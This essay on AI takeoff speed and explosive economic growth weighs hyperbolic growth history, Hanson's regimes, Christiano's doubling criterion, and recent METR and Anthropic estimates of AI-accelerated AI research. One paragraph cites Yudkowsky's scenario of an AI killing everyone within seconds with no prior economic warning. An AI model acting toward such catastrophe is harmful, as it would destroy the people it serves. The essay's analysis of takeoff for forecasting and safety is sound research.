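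Random shocks could make the curve fail the test, but probably not often. With Roodman's preferred constants, output would double in the year after a four-year doubling only if growth that year were more than two standard deviations above its expected rate.

### Acceleration without a singularity

Output can also accelerate smoothly without becoming infinite at a finite date. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the crucial quantity is the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. When AI helps build better AI, a trip includes designing, training and deploying the next system. If each trip takes at least some fixed time, growth can't reach infinity in finite time, however large each improvement is.

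Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reached a similar result for a model of AI software that helps to improve itself. With any fixed delay before improvements take effect, capability grows doubly exponentially but never becomes infinite in finite time. Its growth rate rises by a roughly constant percentage each year.

Removing the singularity doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff, because such a path can pass or fail Christiano's criterion. If world output followed it, a four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling only if the growth rate rose by less than about 93 percent a year. With the constants that Li and colleagues use for illustration, this requires a delay of more than about six months.

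### A fast-growing sector in an ordinary economy

Under the regime reading, too, acceleration could be smooth or sudden. An economy might produce 100 in total, with 99 from an old sector that grows by 3 percent a year and 1 from a new sector that quadruples every year.

| Year | Old sector | New sector | Total | Growth over the year before | Total if the new sector only doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
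| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 4 | 106 | 6% | 104 |
| 2 | 105 | 16 | 121 | 14% | 109 |
| 3 | 108 | 64 | 172 | 42% | 116 |
| 4 | 111 | 256 | 367 | 113% | 127 |

The criterion is not met, because when output begins its first one-year doubling, shortly before year 3, it is only about two thirds larger than it was four years earlier. Yet neither sector's growth rate ever changes, and total growth rises continuously. The takeoff is fast because the new sector is too small to affect the total much until it is about to dominate it. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this argument about AI, which could improve gradually for years without much effect on world output.

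If the new sector only doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year, because the slower-growing old sector keeps the average below that rate. The economy therefore has no fast takeoff by the version of the criterion that uses a one-year doubling. It does have one by the eight-year version, because output grows by only 86 percent in the eight years before it first doubles within two years.

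In a reply to that post, Christiano put the dividing line at an AI sector that triples every year. If the old sector grows 3 percent a year, a more precise figure is about 3.2-fold growth a year.

The starting share does not affect the result if both growth rates stay constant. A new sector that starts at 0.01 instead of 1 goes through almost the same sequence 3.3 years later. The share matters when the new sector's growth speeds up. Suppose the sector doubles yearly for a while, then starts to grow tenfold each year. The criterion fails if the change comes when the sector makes up 5 percent of output, but if it comes at 75 percent, a four-year doubling has already taken place.

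Christiano thought the biggest open question was probably how large AI revenue would grow before AI became transformative. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if that revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether to expect a slow takeoff would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

### How substitution changes the result

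Simple addition assumes that the new sector can do without the old one. In practice, AI systems need electricity, buildings, machines and people, at least at first. Hanson's CES formula can represent this with its power *a*, which is 1 for simple addition and lower when the sectors complement each other. Keeping the two growth rates from the example, 3 percent a year and fourfold a year, the formula gives these results:

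| Power *a* | Growth in output over the four years before its first one-year doubling | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3-fold | Fails |
| 1 | 1.7-fold | Fails |
| 0.75 | just over 2-fold | Met |
| 0.5 | 2.9-fold | Met |

A modest amount of complementarity is enough to turn a fast takeoff into a slow one, which supports Christiano's main reason for expecting a slower takeoff than simple addition implies. He gave perhaps a 30 percent chance that complementarity would be enough by itself to make takeoff slow if AI could handle short tasks much earlier than long ones. He also expected delays because AI research needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers would not double progress.

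He also saw forces in the other direction. A large part of AI labour might go into AI research, while only a small minority of people work on it. AI progress would then speed up when AI did the work of millions of people, long before it could match the output of billions. One commenter disagreed with him and thought complementarity was low enough to ignore. Nobody in the exchange had an estimate of how easily future AI could replace the rest of the economy.

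In the 2020 discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano described an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. Once it made up a tenth of the economy, it would add about five percentage points to yearly growth, and about ten one or two years later. He still thought a fast takeoff was unlikely. In the later exchange, he raised its probability from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, but nearly all of that was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. He therefore still mainly expected continuous change, and he gave less than 10 percent to a leap that almost skips the intermediate stages.

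### Earlier transitions under the same test

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the criterion to the historical record by checking, for each date, how long world output had taken to double and whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

World output appears to have doubled on two occasions without having first doubled within a period four times as long. It doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Both cases fall around the spread of farming. Growth after 1300 was nearly a third case, but output had already doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

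The industrial revolution was slow by Christiano's definition, so a regime shift can make a lasting change to how an economy works and still be slow. The result for farming agrees with Hanson's finding that farming brought the sharper transition. This is hardly independent support, because most of the output figures come from De Long's series, which Hanson also used.

### Hanson's forecast of the next regime

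Hanson extended the pattern of past regimes to estimate how fast the next one might grow. In the May 2000 version of his CES model, output under industry doubles every 6.3 years. The doubling time had halved 7.9 times between hunting and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. Hanson also counted a halving of 7.3 times between the growth of animal brains and the growth of human hunting. Halving 6.3 years by each of these amounts gives

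1.3 weeks, 2.3 weeks and 2.1 weeks

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it is not precise. It rests on only two transitions, because the estimate for brains does not measure output. Starting from today's doubling time of about 23 years instead of 6.3 years would give a new doubling time of five to eight weeks.

The plain sum of exponentials gives a far wider range, from about 18 days to four years. When Hanson (1998) first announced the idea in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he mentions days but writes that history only "weakly suggests" such a regime within the next century.

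The next regime's arrival date is even less certain. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming had, the CES model implies that the next regime should have begun in 1976 or 1996. When Hanson counted only the growth of each mode itself while it was dominant, he got 2067 or 2075.

Hanson simulated a transition to a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, keeping the strong complementarity he had estimated for industry. In the simulation, the new regime has almost no effect in 2040 and raises the growth rate by 6 percent of its previous value in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor since 2040 than in the two million years before. In a later Overcoming Bias post, he expected the change to take less than five years.

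This simulated transition is smooth in the sense that growth passes through every intermediate rate, but it fails Christiano's criterion. If the old economy grows by 3 percent a year, output under Hanson's formula rises by only about 40 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling. Complementarity slows the transition, but not enough to meet the criterion when the new sector doubles every few weeks.

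A less extreme regime might never meet the criterion. Hanson notes that even a "slow" successor with a two-year doubling time would complete twenty doublings in forty years. Output would grow about a millionfold in that time without ever doubling within a year.

### How much warning each path would give

In Roodman's annual data, world growth never exceeded 7.3 percent after 1950, so a higher rate would be a clear warning. On a hyperbolic curve with B = 0.55, growth passes that rate about 23 years before the first one-year doubling begins. In the example with a sector that quadruples yearly, the gap is about two and a half years. Anyone tracking the new sector instead of total output would notice its growth much earlier.

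A return to the historical curve from today's growth rate would give even more warning. If the doubling that begins now takes 23 years and B is 0.55, the first four-year doubling is about 60 years away. Roodman's median explosion date of 2047 is much earlier because his model starts from too high a growth rate. The one-year doublings that some forecast by the 2040s would therefore require AI to raise growth much faster than the long-run pattern would from here. Davidson argues in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that AI could restore the feedback from output to ideas, but that would not necessarily return growth to the old curve.

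Random timing also limits how much warning anyone gets. Li and colleagues modelled AI software improvements that arrive at random times, but more often as the software gets better. If each improvement raises capability by 10 percent, their illustrative constants imply an explosion after 17 months on average. The standard deviation is about 14 percent of the expected time remaining, and that percentage is still about the same when only one month is left on average.

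They also calculated how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from a steady rate. For small steps, the number is approximately

(12 × z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is how much the logarithm of the arrival rate rises with each improvement, and z is 1.645 if the observer accepts a 5 percent chance of each kind of mistake. With 10 percent improvements, the formula gives about 29 improvements, which would take around 11 of the expected 17 months and make software about 16 times as capable as at the start. With 1 percent improvements, the observer could tell after about two fifths of the expected time.

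Smaller steps therefore give earlier warning, which supports the intuition that gradual progress is easier to notice. But the calculation assumes an ideal observer who sees every improvement and already knows the original arrival rate and the size of the acceleration. Li and colleagues stress that real observers have only partial records and that the calculated numbers are not forecasts of AI development. Detecting a change in world output would take longer, because output reflects AI progress only indirectly.

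There might even be no warning in the output data before an AI catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios for world GDP, from a modest boost to human extinction. For the extinction scenario, it cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Neither reading of the historical record can rule this out, because both describe how output grows while people are alive to produce it. An AI system could also become dangerous before businesses used it widely.

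### Whether to expect another acceleration

Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than there would be if the hyperbolic history were right, though not necessarily much less. If he were fully convinced that growth had jumped twice, he would still put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. That estimate covers the whole future, so readers can infer little from it about AI or this century.

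The estimated chance of another jump in growth in the next century depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per doubling of output. If farming and industry count as two jumps in twelve thousand years, and jumps are equally likely in any year, the chance is about 2 percent. If jumps are equally likely in any doubling of output, the chance is about 40 percent, because there have been two in nearly 16 doublings and another century of 3.1 percent growth would bring a little over four more. Two events are too few to support either estimate, but the difference between the methods explains much of the disagreement about how surprising another acceleration would be.

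Christiano, who counts doublings of output, accepted that decades of slowing growth make continued stagnation more likely. He concluded only "maybe, maybe not" from history, but thought this was still an important change from assuming the future will resemble the recent past, and a reason to study the technology directly.

Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations are in the past. His point that ever faster regimes would also lead to a singularity holds only if the pattern continues indefinitely. The regime reading doesn't require that, and Hanson himself expected growth to reach physical limits.

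Roodman's view relies more on extreme possibilities than on a most likely path. His stochastic model has an infinite average for future output, so any mixture of forecasts that gives the model even a tiny weight also has an infinite average. The infinity comes from outcomes that cannot happen, so it is a poor basis for a decision. He concludes, more practically, that a small chance that the model is roughly right should raise the odds people give to very fast growth.

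In a note on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered what would remain of his argument for explosive growth this century if better data disproved the hyperbolic history. He thought Hanson's regimes would be a reasonable replacement and would still suggest a dramatic acceleration, possibly somewhat later. He acknowledged that there is no strong reason to expect regimes to follow a regular pattern. But either history counts against the claim that constant growth is normal and that predictions of transformative AI therefore need exceptional evidence.

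His theoretical case would also survive, since most growth models predict explosive growth if machines take over both research and production, but it would be weaker without the historical support. Karnofsky adds that if automation proceeds faster than it has in the past, output in growth models typically accelerates before automation is complete. That favours a gradual rise over a jump, but the rise would still leave little time to respond if the last stages of automation took only three years, as in Davidson's model.

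## AI as a repaired ideas feedback loop or as a new regime

In the growth models behind Karnofsky's argument, AI makes up for slower population growth. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and other workers, higher output can again expand the workforce, as it did before birth rates fell, but now by paying for computers and software. On this argument, AI would repair the ideas feedback loop, and growth would again speed up as the economy got larger.

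The rival argument is that AI would start a new regime. Copying software and building machines have little in common with raising and feeding children, so the speed of the old loop may not help predict the speed of the new one.

### The case for a repaired loop

Davidson gave the fullest version of the repair argument in his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving. He asked whether GWP growth could exceed 30 percent a year by 2100, about ten times the present rate and enough to double output every 2.6 years. He called this explosive growth. He dated the break in the loop to around 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they got richer. He argued first that AI would mend the loop if it could substitute very effectively for human labour.

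Davidson's second argument relies on capital accumulation rather than new ideas. In ordinary growth models, each extra machine adds less than the one before because the workers are already busy. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit mostly disappears, and capital produces output that buys more capital. This mechanism barely existed in the farming era, so it would work even if past growth wasn't hyperbolic.

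His third argument is that growth has risen greatly before and nobody fully understands why, so 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries are not enough to rule out another rise.

He also describes a simple extrapolation. World growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, which suggests that it could reach 30 percent within a few decades. Taken literally, this pattern has already failed. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500, so the third should have taken about 40 years and brought growth to 30 percent in the 1940s.

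Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was also highly plausible. The economists in the survey he used were much more sceptical. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average up to 2100. He gave their view limited weight, because few specialised in such long-range forecasts, the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century, and nobody asked them about extreme outcomes.

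Karnofsky's version, on Cold Takes, centres on what he calls PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He thinks automating research would be enough for explosive growth even if people still had to produce the goods, drive the lorries and care for patients.

### How much of the work AI must do

Economic theory on this question goes back to a 2017 paper in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which AI automation would accelerate growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as depending on whether diminishing returns to research or self-improving machines have the stronger effect.

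A small model shows what decides the contest. Suppose AI already does all research. Let A be the level of technology and K the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI:

output = A × K^(1−F)

yearly change in K = s × output

yearly change in A = g × K × A^φ

F is the share of production that depends on inputs, such as land and human workers, that extra output can't increase. As before, a lower φ means ideas get harder to find.

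A 1 percent gain in technology eventually lets the economy support 1/F percent more machines. But after that gain, further discoveries are harder, and it takes (1 − φ) percent more machines to keep technology growing at the same rate. Growth accelerates if the gain pays for more machines than the next round of research needs:

F × (1 − φ) < 1

Kremer's model has the same condition, with land's share in place of F. In a Malthusian economy, population grew with output, so F included only land. The demographic transition added human labour to F, and AI could remove it again.

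Roodman's simulation gave natural resources a share of 0.1, and people and their education a combined share of 0.6. With those numbers, the condition becomes:

| Human work in production that AI takes over | F | φ needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | above −0.4 |
| Half | 0.4 | above −1.5 |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | above −3 |
| All | 0.1 | above −9 |

Karnofsky's claim about research therefore depends on how hard ideas are to find. If φ is 0.2, as Roodman estimated from the long-run record, automating research alone is enough. If φ is −3, as he calculated from modern American data, AI must also take over more than three quarters of the work in the rest of the economy.

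The model also assumes that F stays fixed however many machines there are. If the remaining human tasks are hard to replace, F could rise again as machine work becomes abundant, which could stop the acceleration.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in AI development in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Suppose that training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 45 percent, and would fall by only half even if that step became free. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other step. They call this a "growth spurt", and it resembles the S-curve version of the regime reading.

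Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already met such a limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so human review became the constraint.

### Why the old exponent may not carry over

The new-regime argument starts from how much faster AI can multiply than people can. At its fastest, world population grew at a rate that would double it in about 33 years, and each new person needs years of schooling before doing research. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as their computers can hold. The constant s, which sets the overall pace in the hyperbolic equation, came from harvests, births and the slow spread of farming methods, so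 there is no reason for it to stay the same.

The scale exponent would probably change too. When growth accelerates in the small model above, it approaches a hyperbolic path with

B = (1 − F(1 − φ)) / (1 + F + (1 − F)(2 − φ))

If F is 0.1, B is 0.34 when φ is 0.2 and 0.11 when φ is −3. Kremer's formula gives 0.92 and 0.60 for the same values. The exponents differ because Kremer's population adjusts to technology until income returns to subsistence, while the stock of machines has to build up through investment. AI could therefore restore the feedback from output to ideas without restoring the curve Roodman fitted to the past. Growth might start from a much higher rate and then accelerate less with each doubling.

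The two accounts overlap, since AI could both repair the ideas feedback loop and give it new constants. That change would count as a new regime if regimes are defined by their sources of growth, and as a repaired loop if the main criterion is whether growth rises with scale.

The seven-month doubling is also a poor guide to how fast a repaired loop would run. World output is growing at about 3 percent a year, so computing power is growing this fast largely because investors are putting a larger share of world output into it. Once that share stops rising, as it eventually must, computing power can grow only as fast as output, plus whatever chipmakers gain by making chips cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. The current boom therefore resembles a country moving more of its people into research more than an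 economy whose extra output produces more researchers.

### A smaller loop inside the laboratories

Most of the recent evidence concerns a feedback loop within AI research, rather than one that involves world output. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable and therefore more helpful to them. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this loop could keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in human researchers or computing power.

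They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power developers need to train a model of given ability. The loop sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

1. The growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so this is about 1.
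2. The proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index. Almost nobody has measured this.
3. The number of points gained from better algorithms. The estimate is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies of the earlier period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is less than the required 15 percent, a rate that would compound to a ninefold gain.

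Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seemed to be getting stronger. They thought the fourfold figure was too high, so the shortfall may be larger than it looks. But the 9 percent is an average over a period when the gain per point was probably rising, so the latest value could be higher. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the researchers called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

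A loop below the threshold could still roughly double a laboratory's progress, though it would not keep accelerating by itself. At 9 percent per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. The first gain from a one-off increase in research effort then leads to a second gain 0.56 times as large, which leads to a third 0.56 times as large as the second, and so on. Together the gains total 2.3 times the first, after which the extra progress stops.

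*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number, loosely based on the one used for epidemics, that compares the feedback from AI to research with the rising difficulty of research. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. A system can cross that level before anyone sees faster progress, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

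Even a self-sustaining loop in the laboratories might not accelerate world output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad abilities, which are useful across the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at messier work. Training data could also run short, and some new algorithms save computing power only in very large models, so laboratories need larger computers to benefit fully from them.

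### Anthropic's measurements and METR's check

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In over 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area measured.

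Anthropic reported these figures itself, and Claude helped to produce them. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and work records. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. A model that sees work only through documents could easily misjudge how much human effort went into it. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster the company makes progress.

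Anthropic was more cautious about speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

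The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing researchers and examining results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

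METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI but considered that share very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level, which is close to Anthropic's private estimate but short of a doubling.

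The doubling is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers go faster.

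METR's findings also show that individual productivity gains can differ greatly from overall progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. That is more than the ninefold gain in the calculation above, but it doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. The required gain rises with each new model and would be about nineteenfold if this one scores five points more than Opus 4.8. Writing code faster also doesn't make experiments finish sooner. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing.

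It is also unclear whether AI progress has accelerated smoothly or in a step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves on four measures of AI capability, scoring each curve on data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That sounds more like one important invention than a feedback loop that strengthens steadily. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the models Anthropic has released could fit a single jump with no change in the pace afterwards. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, but they cover only a few months.

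### What would favour each account

The repair argument requires spending on computers to keep producing more research, so research output is the first thing to watch. METR tested this with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that each 1 percent gain took roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record and up to $10,000 each, enough for a gain of about 4 percent at the human cost, but the models made only small contributions.

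One contest is weak evidence, especially since METR considers the human price very uncertain. Measuring how the gains change with spending would be more informative. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. If AI research works like this, extra computing power soon adds very little, and each better model brings a burst of easy gains that then runs out. If results keep rising with computing power while the number of human researchers stays the same, the link from output to ideas is working again.

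AI's share of world output matters because the old loop between output and ideas ran through the whole economy. AI's measured effect has been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Faster progress inside AI companies is therefore not yet evidence that the loop has returned.

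A rise in AI's share of the economy would not by itself favour either account, because world growth would rise with that share under both. Under a new regime with its own steady rate, growth would then level off, whereas in a repaired loop it would keep rising even after AI made up most of the economy. Knowing whether the AI sector's own growth rate increases with its size would therefore help distinguish the two. Revenue at the leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but companies often grow fast when they are small, and much of that revenue may come from customers switching from other products.

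World growth would be the most direct evidence, though the slowest to arrive. On a curve with B = 0.55 that starts from growth of 3.1 percent, growth would reach 4.5 percent after output doubled and 6.6 percent after it doubled again. If growth instead rose to 10 percent while output increased by only half, that would point to a new regime, because the exponent over that period would be about 2.9, far above any estimate from the historical record. A smaller jump, to 7 or 8 percent, would be ambiguous, because growth is now well below Roodman's fitted curve and might just be returning to it.

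After growth jumped to 10 percent a year, output would double in about seven years. If B were 0.55, growth would rise to 14.6 percent over that doubling, which should be easy to see. With the lower exponents from the small model, it would rise only to between 10.8 and 12.6 percent. Ordinary booms and recessions could then hide the difference between a repaired loop and a new steady rate until output had doubled at least once more.
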